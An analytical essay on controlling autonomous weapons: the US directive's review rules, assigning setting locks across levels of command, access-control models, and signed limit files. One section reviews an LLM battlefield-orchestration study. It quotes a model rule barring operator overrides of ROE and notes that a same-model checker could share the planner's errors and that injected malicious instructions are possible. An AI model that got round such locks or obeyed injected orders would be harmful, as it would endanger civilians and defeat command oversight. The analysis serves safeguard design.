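Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. A modified weapon needs new approval at both stages if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

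Some items on that list closely resemble settings. A battery that added a target type, or moved its operating area from desert to city, could use the munition in ways the three officials had not considered. The directive concerns modified versions of a weapon but does not specify whether a crew's choice before launch can count as a modification. If the software blocked settings outside the approved scope, the crew would not have to decide that under fire.

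Exemptions from the senior review include supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, but not against people. They also include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, provided the weapon has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. If the battery can switch off human confirmation and let the munition pick its own targets, the munition has such a mode and needs the review, even if every unit leaves confirmation on.

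The target-type setting can have the same effect. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A munition is therefore semi-autonomous if it attacks a formation that an operator has selected, and autonomous if it may attack any tank of a given model.

The directive requires further testing of changes made after the first operational tests, to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. It also requires proof, before the weapon is fielded, that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Locks on settings may conflict with this second requirement, because an approval process slow enough to stop reckless changes may also delay a repair. A faster approval route for changes that only make settings more restrictive could help, although even those changes can have side effects.

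In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, which Scharre calls an escape clause. The waiver clause mentions only the review provisions, so the requirements for testing and human judgement appear to still apply. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, legislative text in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, would require the Secretary to give notice of such waivers. It is unclear whether Congress enacted it.

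### Is the directive still in force?

The public text of the Pentagon's January 2026 memo on AI (Department of War, 2026) mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgement over the use of force. It therefore does not support the claim in Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement.

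The memo could still weaken the directive indirectly. It lists test and evaluation among the areas where the Department must eliminate "blockers", and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, though nothing in the memo suggests that this was the aim. The memo also orders officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with it, and it has a classified annex that could go further. Human Rights Watch's claim may therefore be true of unpublished material, but the public memo is poor evidence for it.

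Better evidence came on 5 June, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary 90 days to issue an update of Directive 3000.09 and ordered an annual review of it. An order to update the directive would make little sense if the January memo had already gutted it. One stated purpose of the update is to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This is the closest any of these policies comes to the comparison with ROE, but the memorandum does not specify which authorities should control which functions.

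The deadline for the update was 3 September 2026, but there is no clear sign that the Department has published it. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the requirement. It is reasonable to treat the 2023 text as current policy for now, though a new version could already exist or appear soon.

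The update could change what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets is itself a weapon system. If the Department agreed, a change to that software could require a new review even if the drone carrying the explosive stayed the same. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated, though, as the title suggests, not rewritten from scratch.

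### The limits that SIPRI and the Red Cross propose

Outside the US government, the best-known proposals for limits come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which published a joint report in 2020. The report sorts possible controls into three groups. The first covers the weapon's own parameters, including target types, area and duration. The second covers the environment in which people use the weapon, and includes steps such as keeping civilians out of the area, which no software setting can do alone. The third covers the interaction between people and the machine, including human confirmation.

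The joint report largely treats these controls as measures to combine according to the circumstances. The Red Cross went further in its own 2021 position. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the duration, area and scale of use, with targets restricted to objects that are military by nature. It would also allow their use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and require supervision that lets a person step in.

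In software, the two positions differ in whether anyone has permission to change a setting. Under the joint report's approach, a commander might allow a longer duration at sea than in a town. Under the Red Cross position, nobody, not even a defence minister, could add people to the list of target types. US policy falls between the two. The directive does not prohibit weapons that select people as targets, but they need the three officials' approval, because it exempts some defensive weapons from senior review only if they attack objects. Neither the joint report nor the Red Cross position assigns its limits to levels of command.

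States have not agreed to make such limits binding. At UN talks in Geneva in September 2026, the US and Russian delegations had several provisions removed from a draft text, according to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian report that relays the Washington Post. One provision would have required a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike, and others would have required AI systems to work predictably and reliably. The account relies on three unnamed sources because the sessions were closed.

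### An illustrative division

The table illustrates this with the imagined battery and does not describe any army's practice. The "holder" sets the limit, and the battery can always choose a tighter value.

| Setting | Main reason for the lock | Proposed holder | What the battery may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target types | Withheld authority, within the types that reviewers approved | Task force commander | Remove types |
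| Area | Withheld authority, within the environments that testers covered | Brigade commander | Shrink it or add places to avoid |
| Duration | Withheld authority | Brigade commander | Shorten it |
| Identification threshold | Testing | Test authority for that software version | Raise it and report the change |
| Expected civilian harm | Withheld authority | Task force commander or above | Lower it |
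| Number of engagements | Withheld authority | Brigade commander | Lower it |
| Human confirmation | Senior review, then withheld authority | Combatant commander, if the review covered an autonomous mode | Require confirmation |
| Behaviour when contact is lost | Testing, then withheld authority | Task force commander, from tested options | Choose to stop attacking |
| Arming distance | Operator safety | Weapons safety staff | Lengthen it |

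Area is a hard case because the battery may know the ground best but may not know where the neighbouring battalion will be in an hour, or that another unit has just sent a column of refugees down the road. The brigade is more likely to know both and is close enough to answer quickly. In a fast advance, the brigade could set a generous limit and let the battery draw smaller areas inside it. The brigade also controls duration, for the reason given earlier about the empty road.

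The authority to switch off human confirmation belongs at a much higher level of command, because doing so turns the munition into a different class of weapon under US policy. Defensive weapons would need a different table, with more authority delegated in advance, because crews defending themselves against missiles cannot wait for a combatant commander. Patriot crews used automatic mode in 1991 for this reason. The need for speed is much weaker for a battery hunting vehicles, where a delay more often means missing a chance to strike than losing a life.

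Preventing units from turning off confirmation may also achieve less than it seems to. Military Times reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. A soldier who has to confirm attacks for twenty munitions may approve them almost by reflex. In that case, the number of munitions per operator would need a limit too.

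The identification threshold is the hardest setting to assign, because it involves two decisions that belong to different people. A commander could choose the acceptable error rate, up to the worst rate that the reviewers approved, a choice much like the one between weapons tight and weapons free. The test authority would then work out which score keeps mistakes to that rate, and lock the score. The battery could raise the threshold but would have to report it, much as US commanders report restrictions on approved ROE. Without that report, a neighbouring unit might rely on munitions that no longer attack half of the enemy's tanks.

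### How an update changes a locked threshold

A score of 0.90 means a 90 per cent chance that the object is a target only if the developers have calibrated the software so that about nine in ten objects scoring 0.90 are targets. Otherwise the score only ranks objects from less to more target-like, and a new version of the model can spread its scores differently.

Suppose testers show two versions of the munition's software the same 1,000 military trucks and 10,000 civilian trucks, keeping the threshold at 0.90.

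| Result at a threshold of 0.90 | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks accepted as targets | 800 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Civilian trucks accepted as targets | 10 of 10,000 | 100 of 10,000 |
| Civilian share of all accepted trucks | 1.2% | 10% |

Ten times as many civilian trucks now pass as targets, although nobody has changed the setting. Version 2 may even be the better model. If it accepts 820 military trucks and only 10 civilian ones at a threshold of 0.97, it finds more targets than version 1 while accepting the same number of civilian trucks, but only if someone raises the threshold. A lock that holds the threshold at 0.90 would stop the unit from lowering it, but would not stop an update from letting more civilian trucks through at the same threshold.

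Moving the weapon to a place with different traffic can do similar damage, even without an update. On a road with 10 military trucks and 10,000 civilian ones, version 1 would accept about 8 military trucks and 10 civilian ones as targets, so more than half of its targets would be civilian. The Patriots of 2003 had a comparable problem because there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. An error rate measured in one mix of traffic is a poor guide to the share of wrong attacks in another.

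The lock should therefore apply to the combination of a score, a software version and a tested environment. When an update is released, the munition would keep the old version or require human confirmation for every attack until testers had issued a new score. This fits the directive's requirement to test changes, but the directive does not mention thresholds.

Updates may come quickly, since the January memo sets a target of having the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. That target is for commercial models in general and may not cover the image recognition in a munition, but it shows how quickly the Department of War wants to move. The June memorandum does at least direct agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

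Software can even change in flight. The Lieber Institute describes an April 2026 test in which Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ aircraft switched between autonomy software from three companies during one three-hour flight. The test demonstrated interchangeable software and involved no attacks. On an armed aircraft, though, each program might score targets differently, and a single locked value of 0.90 would then have a different meaning under each one.

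Someone also has to monitor the error rate after fielding. The directive requires a monitoring regime, but this may not always happen in practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The projects included tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage, so the figure does not show that fielded weapons go unmonitored.

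### Rules that resist becoming settings

Some ROE are fairly easy to turn into settings. An order to stay 50 nautical miles from a coast can be drawn as a line on a map, and a computer can continuously check the weapon's position against it. A declaration that a force is hostile is harder, but still manageable when the targets are equipment, because the software only has to recognise a type of vehicle, not interpret what it is doing. Even then, the setting doesn't cover the whole rule, because soldiers who surrender are no longer lawful targets, and a munition would have to detect the surrender.

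Hostile intent is much harder to encode, because a programmer would have to replace the commander's judgement that force is imminent with things a sensor can measure. For a boat approaching a warship, the software might check for a speed above 30 knots, a course towards the ship, a range below 500 metres and no answer to radio warnings. An attacker would probably meet all four conditions, but a smuggler fleeing the coastguard might too, or a fisherman with a dead radio racing a storm to harbour. A sailor on deck might see the nets and the frightened crew, or remember that the same boat passed at the same time yesterday.

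Human Rights Watch similarly argues that autonomous weapons cannot understand the subtle clues that signal human intentions, though the group campaigns for a treaty against such weapons and its article cites no tests. People make such mistakes too, as the crew of the Gettysburg did when it misread a friendly jet. A stronger argument is that the rule requires the commander to weigh whatever facts turn up, including ones nobody thought of beforehand, whereas a setting can use only the facts its designers chose. Adding conditions narrows this gap but does not close it, and an enemy who learns the conditions can stay just outside them or trick the weapon into firing at somebody else. In a letter to the Pentagon about the directive, a US senator asks how it will prevent adversaries from manipulating weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm (Gallego, 2026).

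A hostile act is often easier to detect than hostile intent, especially when the act is a missile already in flight. A workable division might let the software respond to certain hostile acts by objects, as air-defence systems do, and leave hostile intent to a person. But this rule would still have let Patriot fire at the Tornado, because Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile.

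## How can software permissions follow the chain of command?

Suppose an army lets a brigade commander control one setting of a weapon and a test authority control another. The weapon's software must then distinguish between these people and check every change against the limits set by higher authority. Role-based access control, a mature method in computer security, handles the first task by assigning permissions to roles and roles to people. Checking changes requires something more, because a role either has a permission or lacks it, whereas a limit such as 3 km is a number.

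Role-based access control is a documented practice in ordinary computing, but applying it to engagement settings is an inference. The definition of "tighter" and the counter-drone example below are also inferences. Two published proposals encode military rules for machines, but neither assigns those rules to levels of command.

### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) describes the basic model. A user is a person, and a role is a job in the organisation, with the authority and responsibility that go with it. A permission is approval to do a particular thing to a particular object, such as crediting an account. An administrator assigns both users and permissions to roles, so a user gets a permission only through a role. One person can hold several roles, and many people can share the same role.

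Attaching permissions to roles suits armed forces, where people change posts often but the posts stay much the same. The role of battery commander might carry permission to choose the battery's engagement radius. When a captain hands over command to a lieutenant, an administrator changes the name attached to the role without changing the permissions.

When users log in, they start a session and activate some or all of their roles. During the session they have all the permissions of their active roles. An officer who is both battery commander and weapons safety officer could leave the safety role inactive until a safety task came up, which would reduce the damage from an accidental input.

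*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) turned this work into a draft standard. It became an American National Standard on 11 February 2004, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The standard also covers separation of duty, which divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. The static form bars one person from holding two conflicting roles, such as requesting spending and approving it. The dynamic form lets a person hold both roles but not activate them in the same session.

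For a weapon, static separation could stop the officer who asks for a larger radius from also approving it, but only if each person had one login. Sandhu and colleagues warn that these controls fail when one person has two user identifiers, and a console with a single login for the whole crew would cause similar trouble. Their model also does not cover sequences of operations, so a request that passes through two headquarters before anyone changes a setting would need further software on top of the roles.

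### Why inheritance is a poor copy of command

Roles can form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits all the permissions of the roles below it. In Sandhu and colleagues' example, a physician inherits the permissions of a health-care provider and has some extra ones, and a primary-care physician inherits the permissions of both. That works because a primary-care physician is a kind of physician and can do a physician's job.

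If each level in the chain of command inherited the permissions of the levels below it, with theatre command at the top, then the brigade, then the battery, the theatre commander would hold every permission of every battery, including permission to set a battery's radius and launch its interceptors. A general several hundred kilometres away could change the radius without the crew knowing. Generals can already order such a change, but the order goes to people in the unit, who can reply that a friendly helicopter is about to land there.

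In *The Uses of Role Hierarchies in Access Control*, Moffett and Lupu (1999) distinguish hierarchies based on kinds of job from those based on supervision, and argue that inheriting permissions doesn't suit supervision. In the large organisations they describe, managers who delegate an activity give up their immediate power to carry it out, but remain accountable for it, review how it was done, and can revoke the delegation. The paper relies on its authors' experience of such organisations, not a survey. The pattern it describes is close to withheld authority, where a commander who wants an authority back withholds it openly, so the unit knows it no longer has that authority.

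Inheritance can also undo separation of duty. If a brigade commander inherited the battery's permission to request a larger radius, the same person could make the request and approve it. Inheritance would weaken specialist locks too, because a general whose role was senior to those of the test authority and the weapons safety staff would inherit their permissions to change the identification threshold and the arming distance, although neither permission should depend on rank.

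Sandhu and colleagues use private roles to keep senior roles from inheriting certain permissions. Moffett and Lupu object that private roles multiply and make the hierarchy harder to follow. On a weapon, nearly every dangerous permission would have to be private, so senior roles would inherit little.

Upward inheritance has some uses. Moffett and Lupu would consider letting superiors read any finished work their subordinates can read. A brigade should be able to see the settings in force at each of its batteries. They also accept that an immediate superior may need to stand in for someone suddenly absent, if another person reviews the action afterwards.

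Their main conclusion is that a hierarchy is more useful for controlling who may change permissions than for passing permissions upwards. Sandhu and colleagues describe most of what this requires. Their administrative roles are separate from ordinary ones, so an administrator can grant a permission without being able to use it. Each administrator's responsibility can also be limited to one part of the organisation, within constraints that a chief security officer sets. A brigade commander could similarly have permission to set the limits for that brigade's batteries, but not to operate their launchers.

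The software would also have to record each change, because a setting's current value doesn't show how it was set. Moffett and Lupu note that inspecting a system's permissions can sometimes reveal that a change was improper but can never prove that it was proper. A radius of 3 km looks the same in the weapon's memory whether the brigade approved it or a crew member typed it in without asking.

### What "tighter" means

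Each level of command can now have its own permissions, but the software still needs a test for whether a change loosens or tightens a setting. It should compare the engagements that the old and new settings allow. Comparing the numbers isn't enough, because a smaller radius is tighter while a lower confidence threshold is looser.

Let A(x) be the set of all engagements that setting x allows. An engagement here means an attack on a particular object at a particular place and time, given the score that the software assigns to the object. Setting x is at least as tight as setting y if every engagement that x allows, y also allows:

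A(x) ⊆ A(y)

x is tighter than y if y also allows at least one engagement that x rules out. The same test works for a group of settings, such as a radius and a threshold.

The weapon may carry out an engagement only if every echelon allows it, so the final set is the intersection of all their sets:

A(final) = A(theatre) ∩ A(brigade) ∩ A(battery)

Intersecting the sets of engagements that each echelon allows suits a chain of command. Any echelon can tighten its own setting without asking, because removing engagements from one set can never add any to the result. An echelon that loosens its setting gains only the engagements that all the others already allow. A test authority can add its own set, which then limits generals and crews alike.

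Within a session, a user gets the union of their roles' permissions, so adding a role cannot restrict the user in the way that adding an echelon restricts engagements. Sandhu and colleagues describe an intersection elsewhere in their paper. If an organisation uses roles alongside security labels and permissions set by file owners, a user gets access only when all three controls permit it. Levels of command should combine in this way.

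### A counter-drone battery

Suppose a battery protects a supply depot with small interceptors and may select and attack drones without a person approving each shot. Its radius is how far from the depot it may attack, and its confidence threshold is the lowest score at which it may treat an object as a hostile drone. Theatre command allows a radius of up to 5 km and a threshold of at least 0.90. The brigade cuts the maximum radius to 3 km and keeps the minimum threshold at 0.90. The battery chooses a radius of 2 km and a threshold of 0.95.

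| Level | Radius | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre command's limit | 5 km | 0.90 |
| Brigade's limit | 3 km | 0.90 |
| Battery's choice | 2 km | 0.95 |
| Setting in force | 2 km | 0.95 |

The software applies the smallest radius and the highest threshold set at any level of command. An object 2.5 km away with a score of 0.97 meets the limits set by theatre command and the brigade, but it falls outside the battery's 2 km radius.

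| Change | Who has to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold to 0.92 | Battery | 0.92 is still above the limit of 0.90 |
| Widen the radius to 4 km | Brigade, then battery | 4 km exceeds the brigade's limit but not theatre command's |
| Widen the radius to 6 km | Theatre command, then brigade and battery | 6 km exceeds both limits |
| Cut the brigade's limit to 1 km | Brigade | This tightens the setting and overrides the battery's 2 km |

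The battery can lower its threshold to 0.92 without permission, even though this loosens the setting, because it is only removing some of the extra caution it added itself. Theatre command must agree to 6 km, but its agreement is not enough, because the brigade's 3 km limit would still apply. A headquarters partway up the chain can likewise turn down a US unit's ROE request.

When the brigade cuts its limit to 1 km, the new limit applies whatever radius the battery has chosen. If the software still stores the battery's earlier choice of 2 km, the radius will jump from 1 km back to 2 km when the brigade restores its 3 km limit an hour later, without anyone at the battery changing the setting. By then, the crew may have sent a friendly drone to inspect a fence 1.5 km away. A safer design would replace the stored choice with 1 km, so that the battery had to choose 2 km again. A similar jump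 contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, when a Patriot launcher returned to ready.

The threshold comparisons hold only within one software version, as the earlier example of the trucks showed.

### Where the order breaks down

Radius and threshold are each easy to rank alone, but combinations of the two may not be. For example, one combination might have a radius of 2 km and a threshold of 0.90, and another a radius of 3 km and a threshold of 0.95. An object 1 km away that scores 0.92 is a permitted target only under the first, while one 2.5 km away that scores 0.97 is permitted only under the second. Neither combination is tighter, so a rule that "the crew may always tighten" doesn't settle whether the battery's crew may switch between them.

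The software can avoid this problem by comparing the new combination with the limits instead of with the old combination. Both combinations fall within the brigade's limits of 3 km and 0.90, so the battery may switch freely.

Some orders cannot be expressed as separate limits on each setting. The brigade might accept a radius of 4 km only if the threshold is at least 0.97. If it raised its radius limit to 4 km, the battery could choose that radius with a threshold of 0.90, which the brigade did not intend to allow. The limit has to apply to the combination, and the screen should show the two values together.

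A setting's effect can also change while its number stays the same. If the software measured the radius from the launcher vehicle instead of the depot, driving 1 km east would bring a crescent of new ground into range and leave another crescent uncovered, while the display still read 2 km. Measuring from a fixed point, or comparing areas on a map, avoids this.

A "tighter" setting restricts what the weapon may attack, but doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Suppose that hostile drones fly at 30 metres per second, and the battery needs 20 seconds for each attempt to stop one. With a radius of 2 km, the battery has about 67 seconds, enough for three attempts. With a radius of 1 km, it has about 33 seconds, enough for one. The brigade may have good reason to cut the radius, such as a friendly helicopter route, but the officer who does so should see how many attempts the battery will lose.

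Others may depend on the battery as well. If there is a field hospital 1.4 km from the depot, the crew could leave it undefended by choosing a radius of 1 km, although the usual rule would let them do so without asking. The brigade could prevent this by setting a minimum as well as a limit, in the same way that commanders sometimes stop subordinates from restricting ROE. The battery's choice would then have to satisfy:

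A(minimum) ⊆ A(choice) ⊆ A(limit)

With a minimum radius of 1.5 km and a limit of 3 km, the battery could choose any radius in between. If theatre command then imposed a limit of 1 km, no choice would satisfy both orders. The software could apply the lower limit and alert both headquarters, but the hospital would be without cover until somebody resolved the conflict.

Tightening can even lead indirectly to a mistaken attack. Suppose the battery may make three attacks before it must wait for a person. With a low threshold, it uses all three on birds and stops. With a higher threshold, it ignores the birds and still has three attacks left when a friendly drone arrives, scores 0.96 and is attacked. The higher threshold is tighter by the definition, since it allows no attack that the lower one would forbid, yet the drone is lost only because the threshold was higher. Such cases are probably rare,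 but they are a reason to test combinations of settings and sequences of events before assuming that every tightening is harmless.

### Allowed unless restricted, or refused unless granted

The limits described so far cover actions that someone anticipated. For anything else, the US standing rules are permissive, while secure software usually refuses any action that nobody has authorised. For example, permissions in Sandhu and colleagues' model can only grant access, not deny it, so a user without the relevant permission cannot act.

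In *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, Li, Byun and Bertino apply an older security principle, "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", to the number of roles a user may activate at once. If the system allows only one active role, an administrator has to do extra work to let a user combine the powers of two. If it allows several, the administrator has to do extra work to forbid a dangerous combination. A forgotten step leaves the user with too little access in the first system and too much in the second. Li and colleagues criticise the American standard for requiring systems with sessions to allow several active roles.

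Suppose the enemy starts sending balloons that each release a dozen small drones. Nobody has listed balloons as a target type or forbidden attacks on them. Under the US default, the battery commander could attack one if the rest of the ROE allowed it. Software that refuses by default would not attack one until someone who controls the target types added balloons, perhaps after the drones were already on their way. Software that allows by default might shoot down the balloons, but it might also shoot down weather balloons.

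Mistakes are also noticed sooner when software refuses by default. A crew that can't attack an obvious threat will complain within minutes, whereas a missing restriction may go unnoticed for months, until the weapon hits something it shouldn't. This is a good reason to choose that default, although a complaint made during an attack may come too late.

The two defaults can work together if one applies to the machine and the other to the commander. The weapon would not select an unlisted object by itself but would show it to an operator, and the battery commander could then order an attack under the permissive US rules. This preserves the commander's judgement, but it requires a manual mode, a working link, enough time and someone watching the screen, without which the object would not be attacked.

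The software also needs a default for an echelon that has sent no instructions. Suppose a new brigade headquarters takes over the battery and hasn't yet set a radius. The software could block all engagements until it does, but then a single lost message would shut the battery down. It could instead add no further restriction, so that theatre command's 5 km limit would apply. This second default follows US practice and seems reasonable for a headquarters in the middle of the chain. It would be dangerous at the top, because there is no higher limit to apply if theatre command's is missing. The software should therefore require theatre command to set its limit explicitly.

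### Reporting a restriction upwards

According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, US commanders must report a restriction on approved ROE through command channels, so the headquarters in between can learn of it too. Role-based access control has no ready equivalent of this duty. Sandhu and colleagues mention duties, which are tasks a user must perform, but leave them out of their models because the idea needs more research.

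Software could add the duty to report fairly simply. When the battery cut its radius from 2 km to 1 km, the software would apply the change immediately and send the brigade the old and new values, the time, the officer's name and the reason. The brigade would have to acknowledge the message, and the software would keep sending it until then. The software should never wait for the acknowledgement before applying the change, because the battery would then in effect be asking permission.

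Too many reports would be nearly as bad as none, because a crew that adjusts its radius every few minutes could send the brigade more messages than anyone would read. Routine changes could only update a shared map, while a change that left the hospital or a neighbouring unit unprotected would trigger an alert. The brigade could pass a summary to theatre command, which needs to know that a depot has lost half its protected radius but not every adjustment that led to it.

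### Policy Cards

A newer proposal, *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025), includes duties of this kind. It describes a file that accompanies an AI agent, a program that can act by itself, and sets out what the agent must and must not do. The file lists obligations, which are actions the agent must always take under stated conditions, and links them to the records that prove the agent took them.

Each rule in a Policy Card specifies who is acting, the action, its object, a condition and an effect. The effect is to allow the action, deny it, or require the agent to refer it to a person (escalation). Because conditions can include numbers, a card could hold an order such as "4 km only with a threshold of at least 0.97", which a plain list of roles and permissions can't express. A card can also contain exceptions, each with a named approver, a justification and an expiry time. These resemble permissions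 under the Sanremo method that last only for a stated period. Changing a card creates a new version that needs approval again, so a battery would have to make routine adjustments within the card's limits instead of editing the card.

The paper's banking example shows why defaults matter. One rule allows low-risk payments of up to 2,000 to people the customer has paid before. Another requires escalation for payments of 1,000 or more to a new recipient, and a third denies payments that fail certain checks, such as proof of the customer's identity. A low-risk payment of 500 to a new recipient fits none of the three. Mavračić lists only some of the card's rules, so another rule may cover it. If none does, the outcome depends on the enforcement software's default. A payment with both a failed identity check and a high risk score fits the escalation rule as well as the denial rule, and by the logic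 of intersection it should be denied.

Mavračić also wrote a card for an assistant that helps plan a coalition's drone missions. It denies autonomous "kinetic" actions (physical attacks) and requires escalation when the assistant designates a target, checks on the position of friendly forces, and an unalterable log of overrides. The paper says the format can hold ROE from several jurisdictions without structural changes. That shows the rules can be written in this form, but it is no evidence that an agent would obey them in combat.

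The main gap for a chain of command is that "escalation" requires the agent to stop and ask, but the published description of the defence card doesn't specify whether a battery, brigade or theatre commander should answer. An army could add separate effects for each level, and the software would then need the earlier test to work out which level a request had to reach.

### The battlefield-devices study

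*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests written military rules on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The "Internet of Battlefield Things" is the paper's term for networked sensors, drones and robots. In its system, an operator types an order in plain English, and a search program picks the three rules that best match the order's wording. A language model turns the order, the three rules and the devices' current positions into a plan. The same model then checks the plan under different instructions, in a role called JudgeLLM.

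Ten of the system's 30 rules are labelled ROE. ROE-05 reads "Operator instructions cannot override safety or ROE constraints", so the other ROE are locked settings for the operator. Some of these require the machines to identify unknown people before escalating and to fall back on defensive monitoring when someone's intent is unclear. But the rule set doesn't distinguish between levels of command. Each rule has a priority of critical, high or medium, and none names a commander who could loosen it. ROE-06, for example, forbids pursuit beyond the checkpoint "without authorization" but doesn't specify whose.

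The researchers simulated a military checkpoint with four gates and gave the same ten orders to each of four small models. The orders ranged from moving a drone to handling unknown vehicles at two gates at once. "Hybrid" scoring used JudgeLLM's verdict on whether the mission succeeded overall. "Strict" scoring required every necessary action and full compliance with the rules. The table gives the hybrid results. The number of orders of each type is inferred from the percentages, assuming each order counted once.

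| Type of order | Likely number | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine control | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Unknown vehicle | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Recovery after an incident | 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Several events at once | 4 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Order that conflicts with a rule | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Gemma-2B, the smallest model, also scored 100 per cent under strict scoring. LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 80 per cent under hybrid scoring to 70 per cent under strict scoring. The study concludes that the system effectively detects orders that break the rules, but there is very little evidence for this if the study tested it with only one order.

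That order was "Send all assets to the east gate immediately", which conflicts with a rule to keep at least one device at every gate. Solanki and colleagues class that as a workflow rule, not as part of the ROE, and none of the ten orders asked for the use of force. The study therefore didn't test whether an operator could get the system to carry out an attack that the ROE forbid. Some models sent several devices to the east gate and left other gates uncovered. Strict scoring counted this as a failure, but hybrid scoring could still accept it if the checkpoint was adequately monitored overall. Only the strict score is suitable for a rule that operators supposedly can't override.

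The search step could also miss the relevant rule. An order to attack might share few words with ROE-05, so the rule might not rank in the top three and would then be left out of the model's instructions. The checking step might still catch the mistake, but it uses the same model and could make the same error. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that they used no physical devices, and that an attacker might corrupt the stored rules or insert malicious instructions into an order.

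A lock on a numerical setting doesn't need a language model. Ordinary code can almost instantly check whether a 4 km setting exceeds a 3 km limit, and it gets the same answer every time. The system using Gemma-2B took an average of 4.17 seconds from receiving an order to confirming that the simulated devices had carried it out, and the model's processing took up most of that time. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 125 metres in that time. A language model could still help by turning a commander's written order into proposed settings, which ordinary code would then check against every echelon's limits.

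## What makes a lock hold on a deployed weapon?

A software check that holds a battery to its brigade's 3 km limit is useful only if it is hard to bypass and the 3 km figure really came from the brigade. Commercial software routinely handles such problems with signed files, version numbers and expiry dates, and the US military has put coded locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Applying these methods to engagement settings is mostly inference. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI systems in general, with a short part on weapons.

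### Three places for the check

The counter-drone battery at the supply depot has a screen where the crew chooses a radius, a control station that sends commands, and interceptors that carry them out. The army could put the brigade's limit in any of the three.

| Place | Protects against | Leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on the operator's screen | A crew that has forgotten or misread the limit | A crew that ignores the warning or clicks past it under pressure |
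| Check in the control station | A crew member who enters 4 km, by mistake or on purpose | Commands from elsewhere, such as a spare station that still holds last week's limits |
| Check on the weapon | Excessive commands from any station, including a faulty one | Errors in the weapon's own sensors and software, and people with authorised access to its insides |

A rule on the screen is worth having as an explanation, but it is not a lock, because the crew can still loosen the setting. A lock is easiest to maintain in the control station, where technicians update one computer instead of forty interceptors. But only a check that runs on the weapon itself keeps working if the radio link fails after launch.

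For that protection, each interceptor needs memory for its limits, a clock, and a reliable way to determine its position. A cheap interceptor may have none of these, so the launcher is then the last practical place for the check. The weapon's check also works badly alone, because the crew would discover the limit only when an interceptor did not fire. It is better for the station to reject a 4 km radius when the crew enters it, and for the weapon to repeat the check in case the station's check is wrong.

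Even a lock on the weapon can only use the information it has. If an interceptor's navigation is wrong by 1 km, the lock will enforce a 3 km circle centred 1 km from the intended point.

### From request to approval

Suppose enemy drones have started releasing smaller drones 3.5 km from the depot, and the battery wants a 4 km limit for the night. Theatre command allows up to 5 km, so the brigade can decide.

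The request should contain the exact values, the period and the reason, in a form the software can read. The brigade commander then approves "4 km, with a threshold of at least 0.97, until 04:00" instead of "more range tonight", which somebody else would have to translate into settings. Blycha and colleagues propose a similar rule for single actions. When their system refers an action to a person, the person sees a precise description of it, and approval releases only that action.

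They also warn against approvals by chat message, which some commercial AI tools now accept. People can edit or delete the message, and it is stored separately from the setting it changed, so the record of what someone authorised may stop matching what the software enforces. A commander may still have to approve a change by voice in an emergency, but somebody at headquarters should then put the approval into a proper file.

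### The signature and what it proves

The brigade's computer adds a digital signature to the approved file using a private key, a long secret number that only the brigade holds. Each interceptor stores the matching public key, which lets it check the brigade's signatures but not produce them. If anybody changes 4 km to 40 km after the brigade has signed, the signature no longer matches and the interceptor rejects the file.

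A valid signature shows which key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the commander read the file or even used the key. The brigade therefore has to guard the key, for example by keeping it on a card that works only with a personal code. When a new commander takes over, an administrator should withdraw the old card and issue a new one.

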